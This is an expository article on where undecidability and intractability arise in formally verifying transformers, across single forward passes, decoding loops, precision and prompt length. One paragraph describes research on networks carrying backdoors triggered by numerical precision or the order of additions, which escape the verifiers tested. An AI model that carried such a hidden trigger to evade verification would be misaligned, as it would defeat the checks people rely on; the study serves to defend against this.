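# Where undecidability enters the verification of transformers: the single forward pass and open-ended decoding

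## Forward passes, decoding and decidable questions

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. Verifying such a model means establishing that a statement about its behaviour holds for every input in a stated range, for instance that no prompt of up to 200 tokens makes it output a certain password. Testing checks only the inputs that somebody tried. Whether a general verification method can exist depends heavily on whether the network is run once or in a loop that feeds its output back in as input. The theory behind that difference dates from the 1930s, when logicians distinguished questions that an algorithm can settle from questions that no algorithm can.

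### The forward pass and the decoding loop

Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a finite vocabulary. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the computation layer by layer. The network turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the token and its position. The lists then pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes into every position a weighted average of the lists at that position and the earlier ones, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. The output layer uses the list at the last position to calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary. This whole computation is called a forward pass. A longer prompt has more positions, but the number of layers stays the same.

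A forward pass yields scores for a single next token. To produce a text, software picks a token, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. This is decoding. If $F(w)$ is the token that follows the text $w$, the text after $i$ steps is

$$w^{(0)} = w, \qquad w^{(i)} = w^{(i-1)} \cdot F\big(w^{(i-1)}\big),$$

where the dot joins the new token to the end.

A toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "a", "b" and "stop", and is given the prompt "a b". The first forward pass gives "a" a score of 2, "b" a score of 1 and "stop" a score of 0. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token, so the text becomes "a b a". The second pass runs on this longer text and scores "b" highest, so the text becomes "a b a b". On the third pass "stop" scores highest and the run ends. If the network is changed so that "stop" never scores highest and the model keeps alternating "a" and "b",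 each forward pass is as short as before and always finishes, but the decoding loop never ends.

Sampled decoding draws the next token at random. The softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every token has a nonzero probability, so with three tokens, one of which ends the transcript, three steps from one prompt can produce fifteen different transcripts. Seven of these have stopped and eight have not, while greedy decoding produces only one transcript.

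The tokens that a model writes before its answer are its chain of thought, and there are two conventions for ending it. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, defines a decoder that stops when a special end token appears. Kolaitis and Sengupta instead fix the number of intermediate tokens in advance, as a function of the prompt's length. They add in a footnote that this convention is too narrow for transformers that match arbitrary Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer), which need an end token and no preset number of tokens. Whether verification is decidable depends mostly on which convention is used.

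### Three ranges of prompts

A verification question is a yes-or-no question about all behaviour in a stated range. The narrowest range is a single prompt, as in "Does the model ever output the password on this prompt?"

A wider range includes all prompts of up to $n$ tokens. With a vocabulary of $k$ tokens, there are $k + k^2 + \dots + k^n$ such prompts. The toy model has two ordinary tokens, which give 14 prompts of up to three tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 gives about $10^{47}$ prompts of up to ten tokens, which is finite but far too many to check one by one.

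The widest range is all prompts of every length. There are infinitely many of these, so no computer, however fast, could finish checking them one by one. An answer has to come from an argument about the network's structure.

How long the model runs is separate from how many prompts the question covers. For a single forward pass, a question about one prompt can be answered with one evaluation. If the model may decode without limit, the same question can be impossible to answer by any general method. For example, a model that has generated a million tokens without outputting a password could still output it later.

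### The halting problem

The Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936, has a finite set of states, an unlimited tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table. For each state and symbol, the table gives the next state, the symbol to write and the movement of the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) reports that several other definitions of computation from the same period are equivalent to this one. Turing also designed a universal machine, which takes the number of any other machine as part of its input and does whatever that machine would do.

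A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one algorithm halts with the right answer on every question in the class. The term applies only to classes, because for one network and one prompt, either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. A class of questions about models or prompts is undecidable when no single algorithm answers all of them correctly.

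Turing's example of an undecidable class is the halting problem, which asks whether a given machine ever stops on a given input. Number all the machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$ and suppose that some algorithm $H$ could always determine whether $M_n$ stops on the input $n$. Then we could build a machine $D$ that runs $H$ on $n$ and does the opposite, looping forever if $M_n$ stops on $n$ and stopping if it does not. $D$ is a Turing machine too, so it has a number, $d$. By construction, $D$ stops on $d$ exactly if $M_d$ does not stop on $d$. But $M_d$ is $D$, which is a contradiction, so $H$ cannot exist.

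One can confirm that a machine halts by running it until it stops, but if it never stops, this method never gives an answer. A question is semi-decidable ("recursively enumerable" in the older literature) if some method confirms every "yes" answer in finite time, even if it may run forever when the answer is "no". If another method could confirm every "no" answer, one could decide the question by running both side by side until one finished. Since halting is undecidable, no method can confirm every case in which a machine runs forever.

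This asymmetry is a problem for safety. If a class of models can run any program, running a model can confirm that it outputs the password, but no general method can confirm that it never does, which is what the verifier wants to establish. The same is true when the question covers all prompts, because an algorithm can run the first prompt for one step, the first two prompts for two steps, and so on, eventually reaching every step of every run. Whether the model stops on every prompt is harder still. No finite amount of running can confirm that it does, since there are always more prompts, or that it doesn't, since a run that has not stopped yet may stop later.

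Rice's theorem (1953) extends undecidability from halting to every property of the function a program computes, except properties that all programs have or none has. *Recursive Functions* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) proves it by reduction, the technique behind most undecidability results. Suppose a program $A$ has the property and a program that never outputs anything lacks it (in the opposite case, the roles are swapped). For any machine $M_x$, we can write a new program that first runs $M_x$ on $x$ and, if that run ends, behaves like $A$. The new program has the property exactly if $M_x$ stops on $x$, so a method for deciding the property would also decide a version of the halting problem.

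Rice's theorem covers what a program outputs for each input, not how it computes that output. Whether a chain of thought contains a given token is a property of the computation, so a claim that this is undecidable needs its own reduction. Some properties of the computation are decidable. For example, running a program for 1,000 steps shows whether it ends within that limit.

A particular case of an undecidable problem can still be settled. The encyclopedia's *Computability and Complexity* describes a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops when it finds one. For over three centuries no mathematician could determine whether it stops, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem and thereby showed that it never does.

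### Undecidable and merely expensive

A decidable question can still be intractable, meaning that every known method (sometimes, provably, every possible method) costs more than anyone can pay. Complexity theory sorts decidable questions by how the cost grows with $n$, the number of symbols needed to state the question. For a verification question that count includes the network's weights, the property and any numerical limits. Six classes recur in work on verification:

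- P: an algorithm finds the answer in polynomial time, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ steps.
- NP: every "yes" has a proof of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: a polynomial amount of memory suffices, however long the computation takes.
- EXPTIME: an algorithm finds the answer in at most $2^{p(n)}$ steps, for some polynomial $p$.
- NEXPTIME: every "yes" has a proof of at most exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time.
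- EXPSPACE: an exponential amount of memory suffices.

Each class contains the one above it. For example, PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME because a machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many configurations, so if it runs for longer than that, it has repeated one and will loop forever. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME, NP smaller than NEXPTIME, and PSPACE smaller than EXPSPACE. They have not proved that any two neighbours in the list differ, though most expect all the classes to be different. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it, which makes it one of the hardest in the class.

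According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity*, a modern computer can solve a problem that takes $17n$ steps in under a minute even when $n$ is a billion, but a problem that takes $2^n$ steps in the worst case can't be solved within a lifetime for some inputs of size one hundred. Many instances are easier than the worst case. Satisfiability of logical formulas is NP-complete, yet solvers can handle many instances with millions of variables, though they fail on some small ones.

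Because running time is measured against the length of the question, the difficulty of a question with a numerical limit depends on how the limit is written. For example, we can find out whether a machine stops within 1,000,000 steps by simulating it for up to a million steps. That limit takes seven digits in decimal, twenty in binary, and a million strokes in unary, which uses one stroke per unit. When the limit is in unary, the simulation takes polynomial time in the length of the question, so the question lies in P. When the limit is in decimal, each further digit multiplies the permitted number of steps by ten, so the simulation can take exponential time in the length of the limit. With the limit in decimal or binary, the question is complete for EXPTIME, so no algorithm can answer it in polynomial time.

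The machine is the same in both versions, and a million steps take equally long. The versions differ in the input length against which running time is measured. A token limit in a model's settings is written in digits, so a very short input can permit a very long run. Papers on the computational complexity of verification under a token limit therefore have to state which notation they assume for the limit.

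### One unbounded search is enough

Stephen Kleene proved in 1936 that all computable functions have a common form:

$$f(x) \simeq u\big(\mu s\; T(e, x, s)\big).$$

Here $e$ is the number of a program for $f$, and $s$ is a number that encodes a possible record of a complete computation. The relation $T$ holds if the record starts from program $e$ with input $x$, each line follows from the one before by the program's rules, and the program halts at the last line. The symbol $\mu s$ stands for a search through $s = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ for the first $s$ that satisfies $T$. The function $u$ reads the result off the last line of that record. If no record satisfies $T$, the search goes on forever and $f(x)$ has no value, which the sign $\simeq$ allows for.

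Both $T$ and $u$ are primitive recursive, so they can be computed using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins, and these computations always finish. By Kleene's normal form theorem, any program, however complicated, can be rewritten so that the single search $\mu s$ is the only part that may run forever.

A diagonal argument shows that no design can do without that search and still compute every computable function. Suppose an algorithm could list programs $p_1, p_2, p_3, \dots$ that always stop, and that the list covered every computable function defined for every input. Then $D(n) = p_n(n) + 1$ would also be computable and defined for every input, but it would differ from each $p_n$ at the input $n$, so it could not be on the list. A system that can run every program must therefore allow some runs that never end.

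Decoding divides the work in much the same way. A forward pass is a bounded calculation that always finishes, and the loop around it repeats until an end token appears, which may never happen. For universality, the forward pass only has to advance a computation by one small step, while the growing text stores the record of that computation. Kleene's theorem explains why the weakness of a single pass is no obstacle, but showing that transformers can do this takes an explicit construction of a transformer that runs a Turing machine token by token. The results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect are consistent with this. At log precision, where the bits per number grow with the logarithm of the text length, a single pass can answer only questions from a narrow part of P, but with an unlimited chain of thought transformers can simulate arbitrary Turing machines.

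### What a case may bound

A claim that verifying transformers is decidable, or that it is not, is incomplete until it fixes four things.

Formal models of transformers differ in the precision of their arithmetic. Hardware works in fixed precision, with the same constant number of bits for every number. Theorists often prefer log precision because, as Strobl and colleagues explain, if attention is spread evenly over a long enough text, a constant number of bits rounds every attention weight down to zero. Some constructions go further and allow unlimited precision, so a single number can store an unlimited amount of information.

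In theory, a transformer can take prompts of any length, but real systems have a maximum. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. With a maximum length, every set of prompts that a model could accept is finite, and many distinctions between weak and strong models of computation disappear.

The number of tokens the model may generate also varies: none beyond a single forward pass, a budget $T$ fixed in advance, or as many as it takes to reach an end token.

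The last consideration is the memory that carries over from one step to the next. In the plain decoding loop, the only new information one forward pass gives the next is the token it adds to the text. If the network uses the whole text, its memory grows with every token. But if the next token depends only on the most recent $s$ tokens, the context window, then a vocabulary of $k$ tokens allows $k^s$ different full windows, however long the run. With the toy model's two ordinary tokens and a window of three, there are eight.

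## A single forward pass on prompts of limited length

Suppose a model runs one forward pass per prompt, every number in it has a fixed number of bits, and no prompt is longer than $n$ tokens. A verifier can run the forward pass on every possible prompt and record the scores in a table. Each pass finishes and there are finitely many prompts, so the verifier can complete the table. Any question that an algorithm can answer from the table is therefore decidable, including questions that compare prompts, such as whether replacing one token ever changes the model's prediction.

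*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) states the result for every class of transformers whose components are computable, whatever the number of bits.

The table is far too large to build, though. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and room for 1,024 of them. The number of full-length prompts is

$$50{,}257^{1{,}024} \approx 10^{4{,}814},$$

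and all the shorter prompts together add only about one fifty-thousandth to that. At a million forward passes per second, checking every prompt of three tokens would take about four years, and checking every prompt of four tokens about 200,000 years. A proof about realistic prompts has to cover many of them at once.

### Proofs shorter than enumeration

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer small enough to check completely, to compare enumeration with shorter proofs. The model has one single-head attention layer and no feed-forward network. It reads four integers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest, so there are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The researchers trained 151 such models from different random starting points. They chose inputs of four integers because enumeration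 was not feasible for anything longer.

They first worked out how the trained models solve the task. The attention head gives the larger of two consecutive integers about 3.4 times as much weight as the smaller, and it copies what it attends to into the output. The largest integer in the input therefore usually dominates the result.

Each of their proofs combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation never overestimates a model's accuracy, whatever its weights. Running the calculation on the trained weights then gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that model. This run makes up nearly all of the proof's length.

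The simplest shortcut relies on attention taking a weighted average. If the model is right on every sequence made up of an input's largest integer, its last integer and one other integer from that input, it is also right on the original input. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, instead of the fourth power under enumeration.

Still shorter proofs avoid going through all the trios. They bound separate parts of the network independently and assume the worst for each part, even where no single input could produce all the worst cases together. This saves work but loses accuracy:

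| Proof | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy, average over 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | $2^{47}$, or 140 trillion | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$, or 34 million | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$, or 2 million | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without a refinement for adding up worst cases | $2^{21}$, or 2 million | 0.349 |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than enumeration, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. That loss is acceptable for bounding average accuracy, but the proof is much less useful for showing that something never happens. A guaranteed accuracy of 0.9531 leaves nearly 800,000 inputs without any guarantee, and a single forbidden output among them would make a safety claim false.

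It is also unclear whether the method can handle larger networks. Gross and colleagues tried to replace each of the matrices behind the attention scores with a simple approximation. The individual errors were small, but the proof had to allow for the worst possible combination of them. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network. If so, deeper networks will be a problem for this method, because the proof must allow for errors compounding at each additional layer.

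### Guessing a prompt and checking it

The toy model does not rule out a cleverer method that could verify every transformer efficiently. Sälzer and colleagues show that such a method is very unlikely to exist. They study transformer encoders, which read a text and accept or reject it without generating anything, and ask whether a given encoder accepts at least one text of at most $n$ tokens.

Many verification questions have this form. For example, suppose an encoder should accept a file only if every key in it comes directly before a permitted value. To verify this, we ask whether the encoder accepts any file that breaks the rule. If it accepts none, the encoder is safe in this respect.

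As with limits on a program's running time, the complexity depends on how $n$ is written. The problem is NP-complete if $n$ is in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if $n$ is in binary.

Both upper bounds come from guess and check. To prove that the encoder accepts a forbidden text, it is enough to supply the text, which one forward pass can check in time polynomial in the size of the network and the length of the text. When $n$ is written in unary, the text is no longer than the problem instance, so the problem is in NP. When $n$ is written in binary, the text can be exponentially longer than the instance, so the problem is in NEXPTIME.

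The unary version is usually more natural for a real model. If a network stores a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, writing down its weights takes at least as much space as writing its length limit in unary. Counting the weights as part of the verification problem's input therefore removes the exponential gap for such a network.

Sälzer and colleagues use tiling puzzles to prove the lower bounds. Each puzzle has a finite set of tile types, rules about which types may lie next to each other or one above the other, and a fixed first and last tile. The rows form a triangle, with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. Writing out the rows in order, with one token per tile, turns a tiling into a text.

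An encoder with four layers can check whether a text is a correct tiling:

1. The first two layers calculate the row and column of every tile from its position in the text.
2. In the third layer, one attention head looks at the previous token, another at the next token, and a third at the tile directly below. The tile below one in row $r$ is exactly $r$ tokens further on. A small feed-forward network then checks the rules.
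3. The fourth layer collects the results at the last token, and the encoder accepts if there is no violation.

This encoder accepts some text exactly if the puzzle has a solution. Tiling puzzles are hard because their rows can represent the successive states of a computation, with the rules forcing each row to follow from the one above. A fast method for checking whether an encoder accepts any text of limited length would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, or every problem in NEXPTIME if the limit is written in binary.

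Checking whether a transformer accepts a given prompt is easy, but finding a prompt it accepts is hard. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a single forward pass at log precision can only solve problems in uniform TC⁰. This class contains the problems solvable by circuits with a constant number of layers and a polynomial number of gates that count their true inputs and compare the count with a threshold. Unless TC⁰ equals NP, which hardly anyone believes, no such transformer can tell for every logical formula whether some assignment makes it true. Yet deciding whether any prompt makes a transformer accept is at least as hard as that problem.

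A forbidden text is a short proof that a model is unsafe. NP-completeness doesn't guarantee a comparable proof that a model is safe, and most complexity theorists expect that short proofs of safety don't exist in general. The halting problem has a similar asymmetry, but when prompts are limited in length, a verifier can always determine eventually whether the model is safe.

The lower bounds concern the worst case, which includes encoders built to check tilings, so a trained model may be much easier to analyse. They also rely on hard attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions, whereas ordinary transformers use softmax, which spreads the weight over all positions. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the same hardness holds for softmax. The upper bounds do not depend on the kind of attention, because guess and check works for any network that runs in polynomial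 time.

### How many bits a number has

Engineers often quantise a network before deploying it, rounding its numbers to a few bits, such as 8, to save memory and time. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) concluded that quantisation makes feed-forward networks harder to verify, even though it leaves fewer possible values. Every transformer layer contains a feed-forward network.

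They compare this with verifying a network that calculates with exact numbers and whose neurons are ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the conditions on the inputs and outputs are linear, such as "the first output is larger than the second", verification is NP-complete. A verifier can't enumerate the infinitely many inputs, but it can guess which ReLUs are active. For a fixed guess, the network is a linear function, and linear programming determines in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists.

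Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying a quantised network's exact, bit-level behaviour is PSPACE-hard if the conditions can refer to individual bits of the outputs. Their proof starts from logical formulas in which "for all" and "there exists" can alternate. Showing that such a formula is true may require a truth table with $2^k$ entries, where $k$ is the number of "for all" variables. The proof uses networks whose numbers are $2^k$ bits wide, so that one number can hold a complete truth table. The problem description stays short because it states the width in binary.

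No hardware uses numbers like that. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, therefore separated the possible causes of the extra difficulty:

| Network and arithmetic in the question | Linear conditions | Conditions on individual bits |
|---|---|---|
| Network already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact network, plus a width in binary for fixed-point numbers | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
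| Exact network, plus widths in binary for general floating-point numbers | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

Fixed-point numbers have a set number of digits after the point. Floating-point numbers use an exponent to move the point, so they can represent both very large and very small values.

The results of Alsmann and colleagues suggest that the jump to PSPACE requires both bit-level conditions and a bit width written in binary, although the researchers attribute it to the conditions and not to quantisation. Verification stays in NP if the network is already quantised or if the conditions are linear. A language model whose weights are already in an 8-bit or 16-bit format is an example of the first case, where the verifier can guess an input and run the network on it. So quantisation doesn't push the worst case beyond NP for the networks that people deploy, but it doesn't make verification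 easy either.

Tools can become much faster without contradicting any of this. Henzinger and colleagues fixed in advance all variables whose values were certain, gave each remaining variable only as many bits as it needed, and removed redundant parts of the calculation. On benchmarks for robustness to small input changes, these steps made verification up to a thousand times faster than with existing tools.

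### Real numbers and the exponential function

Much of the theory and most verification software replace the computer's rounded numbers with exact real numbers. Verifying ReLU networks remains decidable under this change. But transformers also use softmax, which contains the exponential function, and nobody knows whether verifying such networks is decidable with exact real numbers.

The difficulty goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, who found an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and logical words such as "for all". He then asked whether such an algorithm exists if statements can also contain the exponential function. The question has been open since the 1950s. Adding the sine function and certain constants as well makes the problem undecidable.

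Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that verifying a certain class of networks is equivalent to Tarski's problem. Besides ReLUs, these networks can contain the sigmoid function

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{e^x}{e^x + 1},$$

the similar function tanh, and NLReLU, which takes the logarithm of a ReLU's output plus one. An algorithm for either problem would give us an algorithm for the other.

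A verification question about the network translates easily into a statement of the kind that Tarski asked about, because each of these functions can be defined in terms of the exponential function. The reverse translation is more surprising, because a verification question is only about whether a suitable input exists, while Tarski's statements can alternate between "for all" and "there exists". It is possible because, by a theorem of model theory, every formula about the real numbers with exponentiation is equivalent to one that uses only "there exists". Isac and colleagues turn formulas of this simpler kind into verification questions.

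Attention contains the same function. If a position attends to two others with scores $a$ and $b$, softmax gives the first a weight of

$$\frac{e^a}{e^a + e^b} = \sigma(a - b).$$

Anyone who wants to verify a transformer over ranges of real-valued inputs therefore has to deal with exponentials too.

A limit on prompt length leaves only finitely many inputs to check. But with exact real numbers, checking even a single prompt may never finish. Suppose two tokens' scores agree in every digit calculated so far. Calculating more digits will eventually reveal any difference, but no number of digits can confirm that the scores are equal, so a procedure that waits for a difference will never stop if they are. With fixed precision, each score is a finite string of bits, so the comparison always finishes.

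Tolerating a small error can also make verification decidable. Isac and colleagues ask whether a network's output can reach at least zero. This problem is NP-complete if the verifier may also answer "yes" when the output only reaches $-\varepsilon$, for some small positive $\varepsilon$. For sigmoid networks, *Verisig* (2018) shows that verification is decidable with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the parameters, and with more layers if every condition is relaxed by a small amount. The open problem therefore concerns only exact answers, where outputs of exactly zero and just above zero can lead to different verdicts.

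### What verifiers guarantee

A verifier is sound if every property it confirms is true, and complete if it confirms every property that is true. An incomplete verifier can be useful, but it sometimes has to return "unknown".

Many sound verifiers propagate bounds. They start with a range for each input value and calculate, layer by layer, ranges that must contain every possible result. These ranges can become too wide. If $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ and the network calculates $x - x$ through two separate branches, a simple verifier gets a range from $-2$ to $2$, although the result is always zero. More advanced methods track some of the relationships between values. Others split the inputs into smaller regions whenever the bounds are too loose, or translate the whole question into logical or arithmetic constraints for a general-purpose solver. Either approach can make a verifier complete,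 but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

The typical guarantee is local, meaning that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a small distance of one particular example. For a sentence classifier, this can show that slight changes to one sentence don't alter its label. It doesn't show that no prompt of up to 200 tokens reveals a password, because the guarantee doesn't cover prompts farther from the example.

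Even local guarantees have been difficult to obtain for transformers. Sälzer and colleagues mention four lines of work from 2019 to 2021 on verifying the safety of transformers and class all the methods as incomplete. When such a method fails to confirm a property, the model may be unsafe or its bounds may be too loose.

The model that a verifier analyses also differs from the program that runs. Henzinger and colleagues cite earlier work that constructed a network which satisfies a condition at one numerical precision and violates it at another, and that found similar discrepancies in networks used in practice. Proving a property of the real-valued model therefore does not prove it for the quantised version.

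In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave well as mathematical functions but contain backdoors triggered by details of the hardware or software, such as numerical precision or the order of additions. Every verifier they tested failed to correctly bound the outputs of the deployed networks. The verifiers' guarantees still held for exact arithmetic, but the backdoors exploited the difference between exact arithmetic and the deployed program. Because the environment triggers the backdoor, testing more prompts in a different environment might not reveal it either.

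### One prompt, several possible outputs

In the enumeration argument at the start, we assumed that a prompt determines its scores. With floating-point numbers, that is true only if we fix the order in which the computer adds them.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and rounds after each addition. The score of token "a" is the sum of 1000, 4, 4, 4 and 4. If the computer starts with 1000, each addition gives 1004, which it rounds back to 1000, so the score is 1000. If it adds the four small numbers first, it gets 16, and adding 1000 gives 1016, which it rounds to 1020. If token "b" has a score of 1010, greedy decoding picks "b" in the first case and "a" in the second, even though the prompt and the weights are the same.

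Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results.

According to Thinking Machines, a language model's forward pass normally avoids operations whose result depends on which processor core finishes first, so running it again on exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same result. The unpredictable order in which parallel cores finish is therefore not usually what makes language models unpredictable.

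The usual cause is batching. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size varies with traffic. For efficiency, the software divides large sums among the cores differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The server is deterministic, since the same batch always produces the same scores. But each user controls only one request in the batch, so a user can get different outputs from the same prompt.

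The differences usually affect only the last bits of a score. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, they can still change which token scores highest when the top two scores are close. During decoding, one changed token alters the input to every later forward pass. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters and received 80 different outputs, all of which were identical for the first 102 tokens.

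Hardware and numerical precision also affect the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Results varied substantially between settings in BF16 and moderately in FP16, both 16-bit formats, and were almost perfectly reproducible in a 32-bit format. Higher precision makes rounding less likely to change the top token but doesn't rule it out, so a verifier can't rely on precision alone.

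Verification is still decidable because a finite sum has finitely many possible orders of addition, so a verifier could in principle check every prompt under every order. There are 105 ways to add five numbers two at a time and about $8 \times 10^{21}$ ways to add twenty, and a forward pass contains many much longer sums. The problem also remains in NP if the length limit is in unary, because someone who claims that a model can produce a forbidden output can give the prompt and the order of additions for the verifier to check.

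Proving that no order of additions leads to a forbidden output is harder for practical tools. Szász and colleagues define a deployed network's output as the set of all results that can occur in its environment and require a safety property to hold for every result. They show that interval arithmetic, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, correctly bounds the exact result of a sum. It also bounds the floating-point result if the order of additions that produces the smallest or largest value is known. Without this information, a verifier may certify a bound that the deployed program exceeds. Szász and colleagues knew of no existing method that is sound when the order can vary randomly.

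It may be easier to change the software than the verifier. Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention are the three operations in a transformer that add up long lists of numbers. Thinking Machines proposes writing them so that they add in the same order for every batch size. This loses some speed, because the fastest order for a large batch can leave cores idle when the batch is small. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another option, because it lets a verifier bound the rounding error.

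Theoretical results often assume such a fixed order already. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, which studies prompts of any length, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) state that their claims about fixed-precision transformers assume a fixed, deterministic order of evaluation. They add that if the order were different, any step of their proofs that rearranges a sum would need to be rechecked.

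## A single forward pass on prompts of any length

A forward pass always finishes, even on a very long prompt, whereas a decoding loop may never end. Undecidability can still arise from the forward pass alone. Sälzer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine, for every encoder run once per text, whether it accepts any text at all, when texts can be any length.

### A prompt that records a computation

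The proof uses the same tiling puzzles and four-layer encoder as the hardness result for prompts of limited length, but the triangle of tiles may now have any number of rows. A Turing machine that starts at the left end of an empty tape can change at most $i$ cells in $i$ steps, so each row is wide enough for the tape at that step. The puzzle has a solution if and only if the machine halts.

To check the tiling encoded in a prompt, the encoder must determine which row each token belongs to. Each position $j$ carries the number $j$ and the sum $1 + 2 + \dots + j$, which is the position where row $j$ ends. In the first layer, the eighth token, for example, attends equally to all positions whose sum is below 8, which are positions 1, 2 and 3, with sums of 1, 3 and 6. One coordinate is 1 at the first position and 0 everywhere else, so its average over these three positions is 1/3. In the second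 layer, the token attends to the position $j$ where $j \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$, which is position 3, and retrieves its sum, 6. Three complete rows with a total of six tiles therefore precede the eighth token, which is the second tile in row four.

This calculation doesn't need much precision. The largest numbers grow roughly with the square of the text's length, and the fractions only have to remain distinguishable after rounding. For a text of a million tokens, the construction uses 81 bits per number (assuming at most a million types of tile), and doubling the length adds four bits. The problem is therefore undecidable even at log precision, where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

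In Kleene's normal form, a program's only unbounded part is the search for a correct record of a computation. A model that decodes can write such a record, and it may never finish. In the single-pass case, the prompt contains the record and the encoder checks it. Each check halts, but the verifier has to consider infinitely many prompts, so the unbounded search is now over prompts instead of the model's output. As with halting, running the encoder on one prompt after another can confirm that it accepts some prompt, but no general method can confirm in every case that it accepts none.

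### Counting instead of tiling

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) show in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that the problem is undecidable even for softmax encoders with just two attention layers and no information about position. Undecidability therefore does not depend on hard attention or on the elaborate position numbers.

Such an encoder can't see the order of the tokens, so a prompt can only tell it how often each token occurs. That is enough to state a possible solution to an equation. For the equation $x^2 = 2y^2 + 1$, the prompt "a a a b b" stands for $x = 3$ and $y = 2$. With an end marker, the text has six tokens, and the encoder checks the solution as follows:

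1. The first attention layer averages over all positions and finds that "a" makes up 3/6 of the text, "b" 2/6 and the end marker 1/6.
2. A small feed-forward network keeps the value 3/6 at every position with an "a" and sets it to 0 elsewhere. It treats the other two values in the same way.
3. The second attention layer averages again. For "a" this gives $(3 \cdot \tfrac{3}{6})/6 = \tfrac{9}{36}$, which is $x^2/36$. The other two results are $y^2/36 = \tfrac{4}{36}$ and $\tfrac{1}{36}$.
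4. The encoder accepts, because $\tfrac{9}{36} = 2 \cdot \tfrac{4}{36} + \tfrac{1}{36}$.

Hilbert's tenth problem was whether an algorithm can tell, for every such polynomial equation, if it has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can. Two attention layers are enough for all these equations because each can be rewritten as a system of quadratic equations. With only one layer, the undecidability result no longer holds.

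The construction also works at log precision. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains undecidable even for two-layer transformers in which only the attention calculation has log precision and everything else has fixed precision.

Their work also connects decidability to the length of texts. Because the problem is undecidable, no computable formula can take a network's size and give a length $L$ such that every network that accepts at least one text accepts one of at most $L$ tokens. If such a formula existed, a verifier could decide the problem by checking all texts up to that length.

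### What fixed precision restores

At fixed precision, a network can count only up to some limit. With rounding to three significant digits, for example, a running total of ones never gets past 1000. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies softmax transformers that have no position encodings and add floating-point numbers in increasing order. In these networks, once a value has occurred a certain number of times, more copies of it don't change the sum. The networks can check that "a" occurs exactly five times, but they can't check that "a" occurs more often than "b" on inputs of every length. The equation-checking encoder needs exact counts of any size, so it can't work under these conditions.

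Sälzer and colleagues use fixed precision to obtain a length $L$ for encoders whose position encoding repeats after $p$ tokens. They cut an accepted text into blocks of $p$ tokens. Because every number has $b$ bits, attention can produce only finitely many weights and sums. A long enough text must therefore contain two places where all the running results agree, and deleting everything between them leaves the encoder's answer unchanged. Repeated deletions shorten any accepted text to a length at most exponential in the encoder's size, which includes $p$ and $b$. Guessing a text of at most that length and checking whether the encoder accepts it then puts the problem in NEXPTIME.

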